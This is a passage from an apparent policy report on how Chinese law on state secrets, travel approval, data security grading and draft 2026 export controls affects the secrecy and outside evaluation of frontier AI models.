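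The tuned version is the hardest item to classify. Its answers might reveal grid records, which is a good reason to treat it like the records, and the ministry would probably require this in the agreement. The original large model predates the ministry's involvement and contains none of its data, so adoption alone does not make it secret. The company could keep selling access to it but could not tell customers about the classified use.

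If the provincial science department has not yet accepted the finished grant project, it could still decide at the acceptance stage that an unpublished method affects China's competitiveness. The company could reply that the method is a trade secret. If the department classified it anyway and rejected the company's objection, the case would go to the provincial secrecy office and, on appeal, to the national administration. The company would have to keep the method secret in the meantime and might miss a planned publication.

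The published papers would stay public, because officials could not lawfully classify their contents after the fact and foreign readers would have copies anyway. But if a paper had disclosed something that was already secret when the paper was published, websites would have to take it down under Article 34 of the law, and its authors could face punishment even if the information had spread too far to contain. Follow-up papers by the engineers who tuned the model would need clearance, while colleagues who never saw the grid records could publish as before. From abroad, the company might look much the same, with new papers and models still coming out but a few familiar names missing from the author lists.

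If the ministry later dropped the model, it would have to consider at its next annual review whether the work still needed protection. Even if the work were declassified, the company could not publish the ministry's material without its consent.

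## Travel approval and secrecy duties for AI researchers

The engineers in the Hangzhou example who tuned a model on classified grid records would have become secrecy-bearing personnel. The secrets law controls such employees' trips abroad and, after they leave their posts, which jobs they can take next. Since 2025, AI staff at private Chinese companies with no known classified work have reportedly faced similar travel limits. These limits don't prove that their research has become secret too, because there are other plausible explanations.

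### The rules for people with access to state secrets

Article 43 of the law, as printed in NPC Observer's chart, divides secrecy-bearing personnel into core, important and ordinary grades by how much secret material they handle. They must have good "political quality" and conduct, take secrecy training and sign a pledge.

Under the State Council's implementing regulation, the employer decides which posts involve secrets and vets candidates before they start. Former employers, universities and local authorities where the candidate lives have to cooperate, and the police or state security can help if the employer asks. The employer repeats the vetting from time to time.

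Under Article 45, the authorities must refuse to approve a trip abroad if they think it would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The same sentence was Article 37 of the 2010 law, although WilmerHale describes the approval rule as new and places it in Article 46. The employer's personnel department and secrecy office first give an opinion on the trip, and the officials who normally handle personnel and foreign affairs approvals then decide. The traveller must take secrecy training before leaving and report on what happens abroad.

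Under Article 46, when people leave their posts, the employer takes back secret material, cancels their access to classified systems and sets a cooling-off period during which they may not take a job or travel abroad in breach of state rules. The 2010 version mentioned only jobs, so the limit on travel during this period is new. Neither the law nor the regulation gives the length of the period, and the duty to keep the secrets continues after it ends. Since 2024, the law has also provided for compensation to staff whose rights suffer because of secrecy.

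An AI start-up with no classified work has no secrecy-bearing posts, so Article 45 gives officials no obvious basis for controlling its engineers' holiday travel. The four articles on secrecy-bearing personnel do not mention relatives.

### DeepSeek staff and their passports

Reports that DeepSeek, a private AI company, was restricting employee travel appeared in March 2025, weeks after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, insiders said that employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 200. It was unclear how many people the measure covered, or whether the company or the state had ordered it. Officials in Zhejiang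 province, where High-Flyer is based, were also screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers.

Earlier that month, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. According to The Decoder's summary, officials feared that travellers would leak sensitive information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Officials did not ban the trips but wanted people in strategic industries to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary.

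Later accounts give different dates for the DeepSeek measure. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (May 2026) places it in March and "earlier this year", but also shortly after the release of R1 in January 2025, so the year is probably a mistake. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) reports that officials gave only advice from March 2025, and that High-Flyer held DeepSeek executives' passports from December 2025. The Decoder wrote much closer to the events, so March 2025 is the better date for the first reports, though High-Flyer may have introduced another measure in December.

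### The Manus sale

Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for about $2 billion. In March 2026, the Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to press reports cited in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. In April, the authorities demanded that the companies undo the sale. Meta has since begun to separate its operations and data systems from those of Manus.

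In late April, China's main planning agency and several other bodies also told AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, not to accept American money in new funding rounds without clearance, The Next Web reported. Moonshot and other start-ups were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China.

### Approval at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms

Bloomberg first reported the approval rule for some staff at these firms on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Bloomberg Law's version, government agencies chose people who did advanced AI work and whom they considered strategically important to the country. Reuters, in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), could not immediately verify the report. Other outlets, including ThePrint in *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at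 firms like Alibaba* (2026), carried Bloomberg's story and so do not independently confirm it.

Accounts of the May report also differ on who gave the orders. Bloomberg attributed the approvals to government agencies. The Next Web described staff handing their passports to their employers under an arrangement presented sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. Both could be true if an agency decides who may travel and leaves the company to keep the passports.

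*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, by the lawyers Song and Guan (2026), is mainly about public officials. It distinguishes an employer's custody of travel documents from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. An engineer whose company keeps their passport is equally unable to leave the country, but may have no official decision to challenge.

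### Relatives

On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the limits had spread to some families, according to accounts by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) and the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now reportedly need approval even for short trips abroad, because officials consider the executives' work critical to national security. Two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the rule, and officials reportedly plan to add more people. According to Newtalk, the measure is not a total travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list.

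InternetUA relays Bloomberg's statement that the sale of Manus to Meta had increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent. Newtalk adds that there is no evidence that the sale directly caused the travel limits. DeepSeek staff were reportedly giving up their passports before Meta bought Manus, so the sale cannot have started the policy, but it may have persuaded officials to widen it. The claim about officials' fear comes from Bloomberg's reporting, not from a public announcement.

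The headline of 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) calls the people covered "secrecy-bearing personnel", but probably uses the term loosely. Newtalk and InternetUA do not use it in their accounts of the same report, and the secrets law has no travel rule for families. If the people covered did have that legal status, it would be good evidence that their companies do classified work.

### Officials can stop travel without classifying anything

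State Council Order 841, which regulates leaving and entering China, took effect two weeks before the September report. Article 4 lets MOFCOM and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The technology does not have to be a state secret. The article sets no maximum length for this kind of ban, although it limits two other kinds to three years. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if telling the person could affect national security.

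CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security is at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific rule. Song and Guan say it applies only after a violation and that officials may not ban people simply because of their occupation or employer. Article 4's wording supports Song and Guan. But they point out that Article 12 of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law lets central departments stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

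This older power better fits the reported limits on AI staff, which began before the new regulation and do not depend on accusations of wrongdoing. It is still unclear which power officials are using, or whether they are using a formal one. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the new regulation only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

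### Do travel limits point to secret research?

Travel limits on AI researchers are weak evidence of secret frontier AI development, because a government that only wanted to keep know-how and talent at home would impose much the same limits. Asia Times (2026) describes the September regulation as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. Officials would have reason to worry about an engineer taking an unpublished training method to an American competitor even if the method was only a trade secret.

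Most of what is known about the AI limits fits this explanation better. They cover founders and senior executives, the people foreign buyers and employers most want. The limits came alongside controls on investors and the reversal of a commercial sale. Restricting spouses does little to protect a classified project, since they should know nothing about it, but it makes it harder for a family to emigrate together. According to The Next Web, the policy could eventually cover several thousand researchers, and probably not all of them do classified work.

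The argument that these travel limits point to secret research rests largely on their resemblance to older ones. China has long limited travel by nuclear scientists and senior researchers at public institutions, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Some of them certainly handled state secrets, but the article also lists top executives of state-owned companies, whose value to the state may be purely commercial. The reasons could also differ within one company, where a few engineers might work on a classified contract while many of their colleagues are restricted only because officials don't want to lose them.

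More detailed evidence could separate the two explanations:

| What to look for | If officials want to prevent leaks and poaching | If the staff do classified work |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Founders, executives and sought-after researchers | Everyone with access to the project, including junior engineers and technicians |
| Start of the job | Ordinary hiring, perhaps with a confidentiality agreement | Secrecy vetting and a signed secrecy pledge |
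| Destinations | Stricter limits for the United States and its allies | Approval needed for every foreign country |
| Foreign colleagues | May work on the same team | Normally excluded from the project |
| Leaving the company | Limits depend on how useful the person would be abroad | The employer sets a formal cooling-off period |

The evidence on destinations is mixed. The 2025 warnings singled out the United States and its allies, whereas the 2026 approvals appear to cover all foreign travel. A document such as a letter setting a cooling-off period for a former DeepSeek engineer would be more convincing, because it would show that the company treated the post as secret, although it would not show what the project was. A list of people who need travel approval would prove much less unless it also included the reasons.

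The travel limits could still make secret work easier to start. If officials already know who the key engineers are and control their travel, they can move some to a classified project without any visible change in the engineers' travel.

### What outsiders lose when researchers stay at home

At conferences, foreign researchers can ask Chinese researchers which experiments failed, how many chips a run needed and what their team plans to do next. They also learn who has changed jobs and which groups are growing. Little of this is secret, but much of it never appears in print. When travel restrictions keep Chinese researchers away, both sides lose this kind of information about each other's work.

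Video calls and conferences inside China can replace some of these contacts. But companies may restrict calls too, since Song and Guan advise them to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They also recommend written limits on what travelling staff may discuss, so researchers who get permission to attend a conference may say less than they used to.

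Travel controls also make absences from foreign conferences harder to interpret. If a well-known engineer stopped attending, an observer might once have suspected a move to classified work. Now the engineer may just be on a list of valuable staff, so observers have to rely more on publications and employment records.

China could also lose some of the people the policy is meant to keep. Newtalk reports that, in Bloomberg's analysis, engineers may have to choose between sensitive work in China and a life abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them from leaving.

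## Whether training data and model weights are important or core data

Travel limits keep engineers in China, and the Data Security Law can similarly restrict the export of the files they work with. Officials can use it without classifying anything as a state secret. If a model's training data counts as important or core data under the law, a foreign evaluator will struggle to get a copy, and will struggle to get the model too if its weights take on the same grade.

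### How data gets its grade

Under Article 21 of the law, in DigiChina's translation, ministries and regions list important data in catalogues and give that data extra protection. Core data is data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and the rules for it are stricter.

The law does not define "important data". The State Council defined it in the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (translated by Sabio), in force since January 2025. Under Article 62, important data must relate to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. It must also be data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, misused or altered.

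Under the regulations, separate state rules govern core data, and the secrets law governs data involving state secrets or work secrets. The Central Military Commission makes its own rules for military data, so a training set that the PLA assembled for itself would probably not appear in any civilian catalogue.

A national coordination mechanism oversees the catalogues. Article 5 of the law provided for it in 2021, although the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* credits the 2025 regulations with creating it. According to LexBlog, sector authorities set the grading framework and companies grade their own data within it, starting by identifying the data's sector. This first step is easy enough for a bank but harder for an AI developer, whose training set can draw on every sector at once.

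A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, gives ministries and companies a common method for sorting data into core, important and general, as Huld describes in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*. The standard has applied since October 2024, and CISTEC points out that it is recommended, not mandatory. In 2022, officials published three drafts of a separate standard on identifying important data, but they never finished it. According to the law firm Linklaters, the 2024 standard absorbed the rules in those drafts.

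The standard's guidance generally excludes data that affects only one organisation or individual citizens. But it includes data that affects China's scientific strength and international competitiveness, such as source code and technical parameters, which could matter a lot for AI.

Article 29 of the regulations requires a company to identify its important data and declare it. Officials then confirm the grade and either notify the company or publish the decision. A company has some reason to overlook important data, because handling it means appointing a responsible manager, assessing risks every year and reporting them to the provincial authorities. But failing to identify and declare important data carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to 2 million in serious cases.

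### Sending data abroad

A company that wants to send important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. Approval covers only the purpose, scope and scale that officials assessed, so a company approved to show an evaluator one set of records could not add a second.

Under Article 37 of the regulations, a company can also export data without this assessment if it has identified and declared its data as the rules require, and officials have not told it or announced publicly that the data is important. This exemption seems to depend on completing the declaration process, so a company that never checked its training data may not be able to rely on it. The article covers only important data, and core data is left to other rules.

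A company that illegally exports important data faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 10 million in serious cases. (The higher range is in the Chinese text of Article 46 but missing from DigiChina's English version.) A company that breaks the core data rules in a way that endangers national security faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and possible prosecution. These fines are small for a large developer, but officials can also suspend its business or revoke its licence.

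Officials can also restrict exports of data with no special grade. Article 24 lets them review any data activity that may affect national security, and their decision is final.

### Four kinds of training data

**Scraped public text** is the least likely to be important data, since leaking a public web page reveals nothing new. The 2025 regulations let companies collect data with automated tools if they assess the effect on the sites and do not break into them. A very large collection could in principle qualify as important data because of its scale, but only if the pages together could cause direct harm that they could not cause separately.

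Public text is becoming less important to developers, however. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (Z Finance, 2026) estimates the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and reports that developers have nearly used it up. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have reorganised their data teams as they turn to bought and synthetic data. In August 2026, ByteDance made AI data a top-level department that buys data for the whole group. Data bought from businesses or hospitals is much more likely than public text to include something that a ministry has listed as important or core data.

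**Hospital records** are primarily personal information, and a developer relying on patients' consent needs separate consent for medical data. One patient's file would not normally be important data, but records covering most of a province might be, because they could reveal the state of public health there. A Guangdong association published a guide to identifying and managing important health data, *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南* (2024), but it is not a ministry catalogue. Any company holding personal information on more than 10 million people also has some of the duties that come with important data, however its files are graded.

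The grade of **mapping data** depends mostly on its precision and the location it covers. A street plan that anyone can see on a phone is unlikely to be important data. Survey-grade coordinates for a port or a pipeline could well be, and those for a military base might be core data or a state secret. Parts of the same map could therefore have different grades.

Article 40 of the law bars contractors that store or process **government files** of any grade from keeping, using or passing them on without authorisation. A company that runs a ministry's cloud service therefore needs authorisation to train a model on the ministry's files, even if they are not sensitive. The law also requires state bodies to publish government data unless there is a legal reason to withhold it, and developers can train on what those bodies publish.

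Real training sets mix all of these. Under 2026 guidance for the financial industry, as described by Linklaters, a dataset takes the highest grade of any item in it, so adding core data to ordinary data makes the whole set core. If other regulators adopted this rule, a single sensitive folder could raise the grade of an entire training set. A developer could store that folder separately, but a model trained on all the data would still have learned from it.

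### Do weights inherit the grade of their data?

Model weights are legally data, because Article 3 of the law covers any electronic record of information. Whether they are important or core data is much less clear, since neither the law nor the 2025 regulations mention weights. Article 19 of the regulations requires generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data, but does not classify that data as important or core.

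The argument against giving weights the same grade as their training data is that weights are only a product of that data. No single number in the file corresponds to a patient or a document, and a thief who opened the file could not read the hospital records used in training. The law grades data by the harm a leak would do, so on this view weights that expose nothing should not have the records' grade.

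A recent draft policy gives this argument some support. On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI, open for comment until 6 December. Under point 9, a company that has built a model and later learns that the data did not comply with the rules can keep rights in the model, if it accepts its legal liability and breaks no other law. The drafters evidently regard a model as separate from its data. But point 9 concerns ownership, and point 12 leaves the Data Security Law fully in force, so a company might own a model that it cannot send abroad.

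The same draft covers "derived data", which a company creates by substantially changing the content, form or structure of other data, for example through modelling. Model weights could fit this definition, but the drafters were writing about material that goes into training, and they promised more detailed guidance on what counts as derived.

Point 5 is less helpful to developers because it gives a contractor no rights in the raw, intermediate or resulting data from work done for a client, unless the law or the contract provides otherwise. If weights count as resulting data, a ministry that hires a company to train a model on ministry files would control the model by default.

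The case for weights inheriting the grade of their training data starts with the fact that a model can reproduce passages of its training text. Someone who holds the weights can keep querying the model, without the filters a company puts on its public service, until it produces those passages. A model can also reveal what its training records show without quoting them, as the one tuned on grid records in the Hangzhou example might. If leaking the weights would do the same harm as leaking the records, both should have the same grade.

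Chinese practice also partly supports this. In agriculture, for example, the definition of sector data includes what people derive from it through statistics, mining and aggregation. The national standard has an appendix on grading derived data, but it is advisory. In October 2026, ministries proposed banning the export of models trained on core data, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). That is the closest Chinese officials have come to accepting that sensitivity passes from data to model. However, they proposed the ban as a technology control, and they would have needed it less if weights already counted as core data.

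The argument that weights inherit the grade of their training data is most convincing for a model tuned on a small set of sensitive records, because tuning can go over the same records many times, which makes the model more likely to repeat them. The argument is much weaker for a general model trained on trillions of words that included a few hospital files. A regulator could measure the difference by trying to extract the records, and grade the weights by the result. Neither the law nor the regulations provide for such a test, so for now a cautious company will probably give weights the same grade as the most sensitive data used to train them.

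Officials could also ignore the training data and grade the weights by what the model can do. The national standard's criterion on international competitiveness might cover a leading model trained entirely on public text, although the "technical parameters" it mentions are probably engineering values, not the parameters of a neural network. Chen Bing's proposal for three levels of control is closer to this approach, since it bases the level on how much a technology matters to national security. If officials took this route, it would not help a developer much to argue that weights never inherit a grade from their training data.

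### What an outside evaluator could ask for

If a foreign evaluator wants to check how a Chinese company trained its newest model, how much the data rules hinder the check depends on what the evaluator asks for.

| Request | Main obstacle in the data rules | An easier request |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | One important item could hold up everything | A list of sources, with samples of the public text |
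| Training logs | Usually none, unless they contain graded data or user conversations | Totals for chips, running time and amount of data |
| Unreleased weights | Unclear grade if any training data was important or core | Testing the model through an API |
| Weights already published | Practically none | Not needed |

API testing also avoids most of the draft export rules. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that offering a restricted model through an API would not count as exporting it, while installing it abroad would. An evaluator using the API could study how the model behaves, but could not check its training data or be certain that the company was running the same weights it sells to others.

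The 2025 regulations do not settle whether showing important data to a foreigner in a Beijing office counts as providing it abroad, so visiting the company may not solve the problem. Even before giving the data to a Chinese testing laboratory, the company must assess the risks, including whether the laboratory is trustworthy.

The annual risk reports might be more useful to an evaluator than the data. A company that handles important data must tell the provincial authorities what types it holds, how much, where it stores them and what it uses them for, without including the data itself. Beijing could share such a report and reveal far less than it would by sharing the training set. But the company writes the report itself, and the report need not cover ordinary data.

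A company that wants to refuse an evaluator's request can easily blame the law, because outsiders cannot see most of the grading process. The evaluator could ask whether the company had declared the data and received a notification. If it had declared the data and heard nothing, Article 37 would remove the need for an important-data assessment. But officials have no fixed deadline for answering a declaration, and could still decide the data was important while the evaluator waited.

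### Whether Article 36 reaches international inspectors

Article 36 requires a company to get approval before giving a foreign court or law enforcement body any data stored on the mainland, whatever its grade, including a saved copy of a public website. A company that does not get approval faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious. DigiChina notes that "mainland" is generally taken to exclude Hong Kong and Macao, so the article probably does not cover logs kept on a Hong Kong server, although moving important data there could itself need an assessment.

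Article 36 does not stop a university laboratory or a private testing company from receiving data, because neither is a law enforcement body. It might if either were working for a foreign regulator that could fine the developer.

Article 36 probably would not cover an international inspectorate either. The Chinese text refers to the judicial and law enforcement bodies of foreign countries, and an organisation that China had joined by treaty would not belong to a foreign country. It is less clear whether the article would cover American officials carrying out inspections under a two-country deal, especially if they came from the department that enforces export controls. Even if it did, it would require approval, which Beijing could give in the agreement. The article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, which would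 suit a deal that also opened American laboratories to inspection.

Other rules may cover inspections that Article 36 does not. TIMEWELL, a compliance company, lists accepting a foreign government's request for a site visit or on-site check without permission as a reportable export-control violation. This rule applies to requests from any foreign government officials, whether or not they work in law enforcement. A data centre that let foreign officials count its chips to check compliance with export controls could break it without handing over any files.

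Beijing has also objected to a foreign regulator's investigation. In August 2026, the Justice Ministry found that the European Union's cross-border investigation of the retailer JD.com was improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. The ministry relied on a different regulation, and the EU was acting under its own subsidy rules, not an agreement with China. The case is therefore a better guide to how Beijing would treat an uninvited regulator than to how it would treat inspectors it had agreed to admit.

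For invited inspectors, the security assessment is likely to be a bigger obstacle than Article 36, because it applies to important data going to any recipient abroad. The 2025 regulations let a treaty override the conditions for exporting personal information, but they contain no such exception for important data. Unless an agreement expressly addressed this, the Cyberspace Administration might have to approve each set of important data before inspectors took it out of the country.

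## The 2026 draft export rules for AI models

In October 2026, two ministries proposed additions to the export catalogue that mention AI models, which the Data Security Law does not. Some of the additions depend on a model's size or the amount of computing used to make it.

### The talks before the draft

Chinese officials had been discussing such limits privately with companies since June, according to Gradient Flow. MOFCOM led the talks and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported in July that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and that the talks covered unreleased models, according to its October article in AsiaOne.

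On 21 July the Financial Times gave more detail, citing two people involved. According to the summary in Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, MOFCOM had asked AI companies about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of their most advanced models. Regulators also consulted chip companies and wanted more control over foreign takeovers of promising start-ups. The next day, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) treated the controls as undecided.

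The unreleased models are the most important part of these reports for secrecy, because foreigners can test a released model but know an unreleased one only from what its developer tells them. A rule that permanently kept the strongest models in China would have forced outsiders to guess how advanced Chinese AI was.

Officials began drafting the rules in the first half of 2026, earlier than the July reports suggested, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who joined the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry developed, and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Drafting could have begun before or after 12 June, when Washington restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models, so the timing does not show whether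 the American order prompted the Chinese draft.

The magazine South Wind Window, in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), instead stresses the sale of Manus. The start-up moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced the purchase that December. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in August 2026 Manus said the deal was off and it was independent again. The October rules fit this explanation well, because they cover technology whose owner or controller becomes foreign, even if no file crosses the border.

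### A draft, and a duty already in force

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It opened the proposed catalogue entries to public comment until 15 November and ordered exporters to start registering transfers of those technologies immediately.

The proposed entries have no legal force until the ministries adopt them. The announcement gives no date for adoption, and it is unclear whether a final catalogue has appeared since comments closed. Once adopted, the entries would join the system MOFCOM described to reporters in July 2025, under which exporters need a licence for restricted technologies but only have to register the contract for technologies outside the catalogue. CSET points out that other laws and regulations, rather than the catalogue, cover how officials review licence applications.

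The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, and before a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or actual controller. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. An open-weight release has no single recipient or price to report, but DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered.

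Registering is not the same as obtaining a licence, and the announcement does not mention officials approving or refusing a registration. It also names no penalty for failing to register. A MOFCOM spokesperson, whose answers Xinhua published, said the purpose was to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks. Read literally, the duty to register applies to everything in the annex, including the technologies the ministries propose to ban. For now, a company could therefore register one of those technologies and then export it, unless another law prevented this. Few companies would probably try, because they would have to tell the ministry their plans first.

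### What the draft would ban or restrict

The 23 AI technologies fall into four groups: large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters, and information processing. The table lists the entries that matter most for frontier AI.

| Technology | Condition | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that provide a service | Trained on China's core data | Prohibited |
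| Large models that provide a service | Trained on important data, with an exception for a trace of 0.1% | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models, including weights and know-how | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten rank | Restricted |
| High-performance agents | Used only or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
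| High-performance agents | Any other use | Restricted |
| Generating and mutating malicious code with AI | | Prohibited |
| Finding software vulnerabilities with AI | | Restricted |
| Designing AI chips, and linking chips at high speed in large clusters | | Restricted |

Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, adds some memory chip designs to the last row.

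Yuyuan Tantian explains that the two data entries apply to models of any size. A small model that a hospital group trained on important health records would need an export licence, while a much larger one trained on public text might not. However, the Chinese wording of both entries refers to models that provide services after training, so they may not cover a model that a ministry trained on core data and used only in its own offices. This would make little practical difference, since the ministry would have no reason to export it.

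The draft restricts any agent technology that meets one of several performance tests. According to South Wind Window, one test is planning a task as a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 90% of the steps succeeding. Another is running at least 60 agents at once, and a third is choosing correctly among at least 200 outside software tools nine times out of ten. The technology is prohibited, rather than restricted, if its only or main use is in defence or another sensitive field. "Main" could be hard to apply when a company sells the same agent to banks and to the PLA. The company could say that banking is the main use, and the defence contract alone would then not trigger the ban.

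A large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests, which cover compute, size and rank. South Wind Window applied these tests to current models and found that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below that limit but ranks in the global top ten.

A company can calculate a model's compute and size from its own records, but the model's rank depends on what competitors release and on whose ranking the officials accept. A model might be ninth in one ranking and fourteenth in another, or drop out of the top ten within months without anyone changing it. An unreleased model has no public rank, so its developer would have to estimate one, and may have an interest in placing the model low.

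### Online access, published work and open releases

The MOFCOM spokesperson said the rules depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model abroad therefore counts as an export, but providing access through an API, website or app does not. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also excluded. A company that installs a restricted model on its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

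The spokesperson described these exclusions only for restricted models. The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners an API to one. If it could not, foreigners would have no way to test such a model without moving its weights.

The proposed controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. South Wind Window therefore expects little effect on Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developers have published the weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion doesn't cover it.

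The exclusion covers what a company has already published. Publishing the weights of a restricted model for the first time would still be an export, but the company could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson said this would let the technology leave China almost as soon as the company applied. Chinese companies would also get automatic licences when they build their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards.

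An automatic licence is much lighter than an ordinary one, but the company still has to tell officials before it releases a model, which gives them an opportunity to object informally. The ministries could also later move open releases to ordinary licensing without adding any new technology to the catalogue. The rules are less clear for academic papers. A published method is excluded, but the spokesperson did not list first publication of a restricted method among the cases for automatic licences. A cautious company might hold back a paper on its training methods until officials explain how the rules apply. The Dacheng lawyers said companies now most wanted clearer operating guidance.

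### Working a hypothetical model through the tests

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The model has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Here the active part is 60 billion parameters. Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

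6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

This is about a seventh of the compute limit. To reach the limit with the same number of active parameters, the company would need about 280 trillion tokens, close to the usual estimate of all the public text in the world. Using all 2.5 trillion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^26, six times the limit, but would count calculations the chips never do. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning after the main run, which would have to use about six times as much compute as that run to bring the total to the limit.

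The model is restricted anyway, because it has more than 2 trillion parameters and meeting one test is enough. The company could avoid the size test by building a version with 1.9 trillion parameters and the same number of active parameters. That version would take just as much compute to train and might be only slightly less capable. But the rank test would still restrict it if it were in the top ten, which makes this kind of redesign less useful.

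The data entries need a separate check. If the company counts in tokens, 0.1% of its 40 trillion training tokens is 40 billion, or about 400,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. That is a lot of important data to treat as a trace, and a larger training set would raise the allowance further.

The exception's reach also depends on whether officials measure the share of important data across all of training or within each stage. Suppose the company later tunes the model on 2 billion tokens of important health records. Those records would make up 0.005% of all its training data, far below 0.1%, but could be all the data in the tuning stage. Measuring across all of training would therefore exempt some of the models most likely to leak important data. The exception applies only to important data, so even a small amount of core data would appear to trigger the ban.

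If the company used no core data, the draft would treat its plans for the 2.5-trillion-parameter model as follows.

| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| Publish the weights | Automatic licence, then outside the controls |
| Install the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
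| Install it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sell the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| Lend a foreign evaluator a private copy of the weights | Probably an ordinary licence |

The company would therefore find it easier to release the weights publicly than to share them with one evaluator. An evaluator who wanted a private copy might have a better chance of getting one by proposing joint research, if officials accepted testing as research.

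### Models that never leave China

The export catalogue does not control training. A military institute that trained a model on its own computers and showed it to nobody abroad would not need to register it or seek a licence. A private company could also keep its best model for domestic customers without asking MOFCOM. The announcement does not require companies to hide a model's existence, and none of the entries makes a model a state secret. The rules could keep a model's weights in China, but its existence would stay secret only if the government used other powers or the developer chose not to disclose it.

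The draft is also milder than the toughest option reported in July. Capability alone would not lead to a ban, since even a model that passes all three tests of compute, size and rank would only be restricted. The bans on models and agents depend on core data and sensitive uses. Closed models would face more paperwork than open ones, which is some evidence that state policy still favours openness. The evidence would be stronger if the ministries had committed to this approach, but they have promised to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. The spokesperson mentioned only removing outdated technologies, but the October draft shows that the ministries can also add new ones.

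## How far open models and commerce keep Chinese AI visible

The export rules that two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026 would still allow companies to publish model weights, and Moonshot released the weights of its flagship model about three weeks later. Such releases are good evidence of how capable Chinese models are, but they reveal much less about what else the same companies are training.

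### Why companies publish weights and methods

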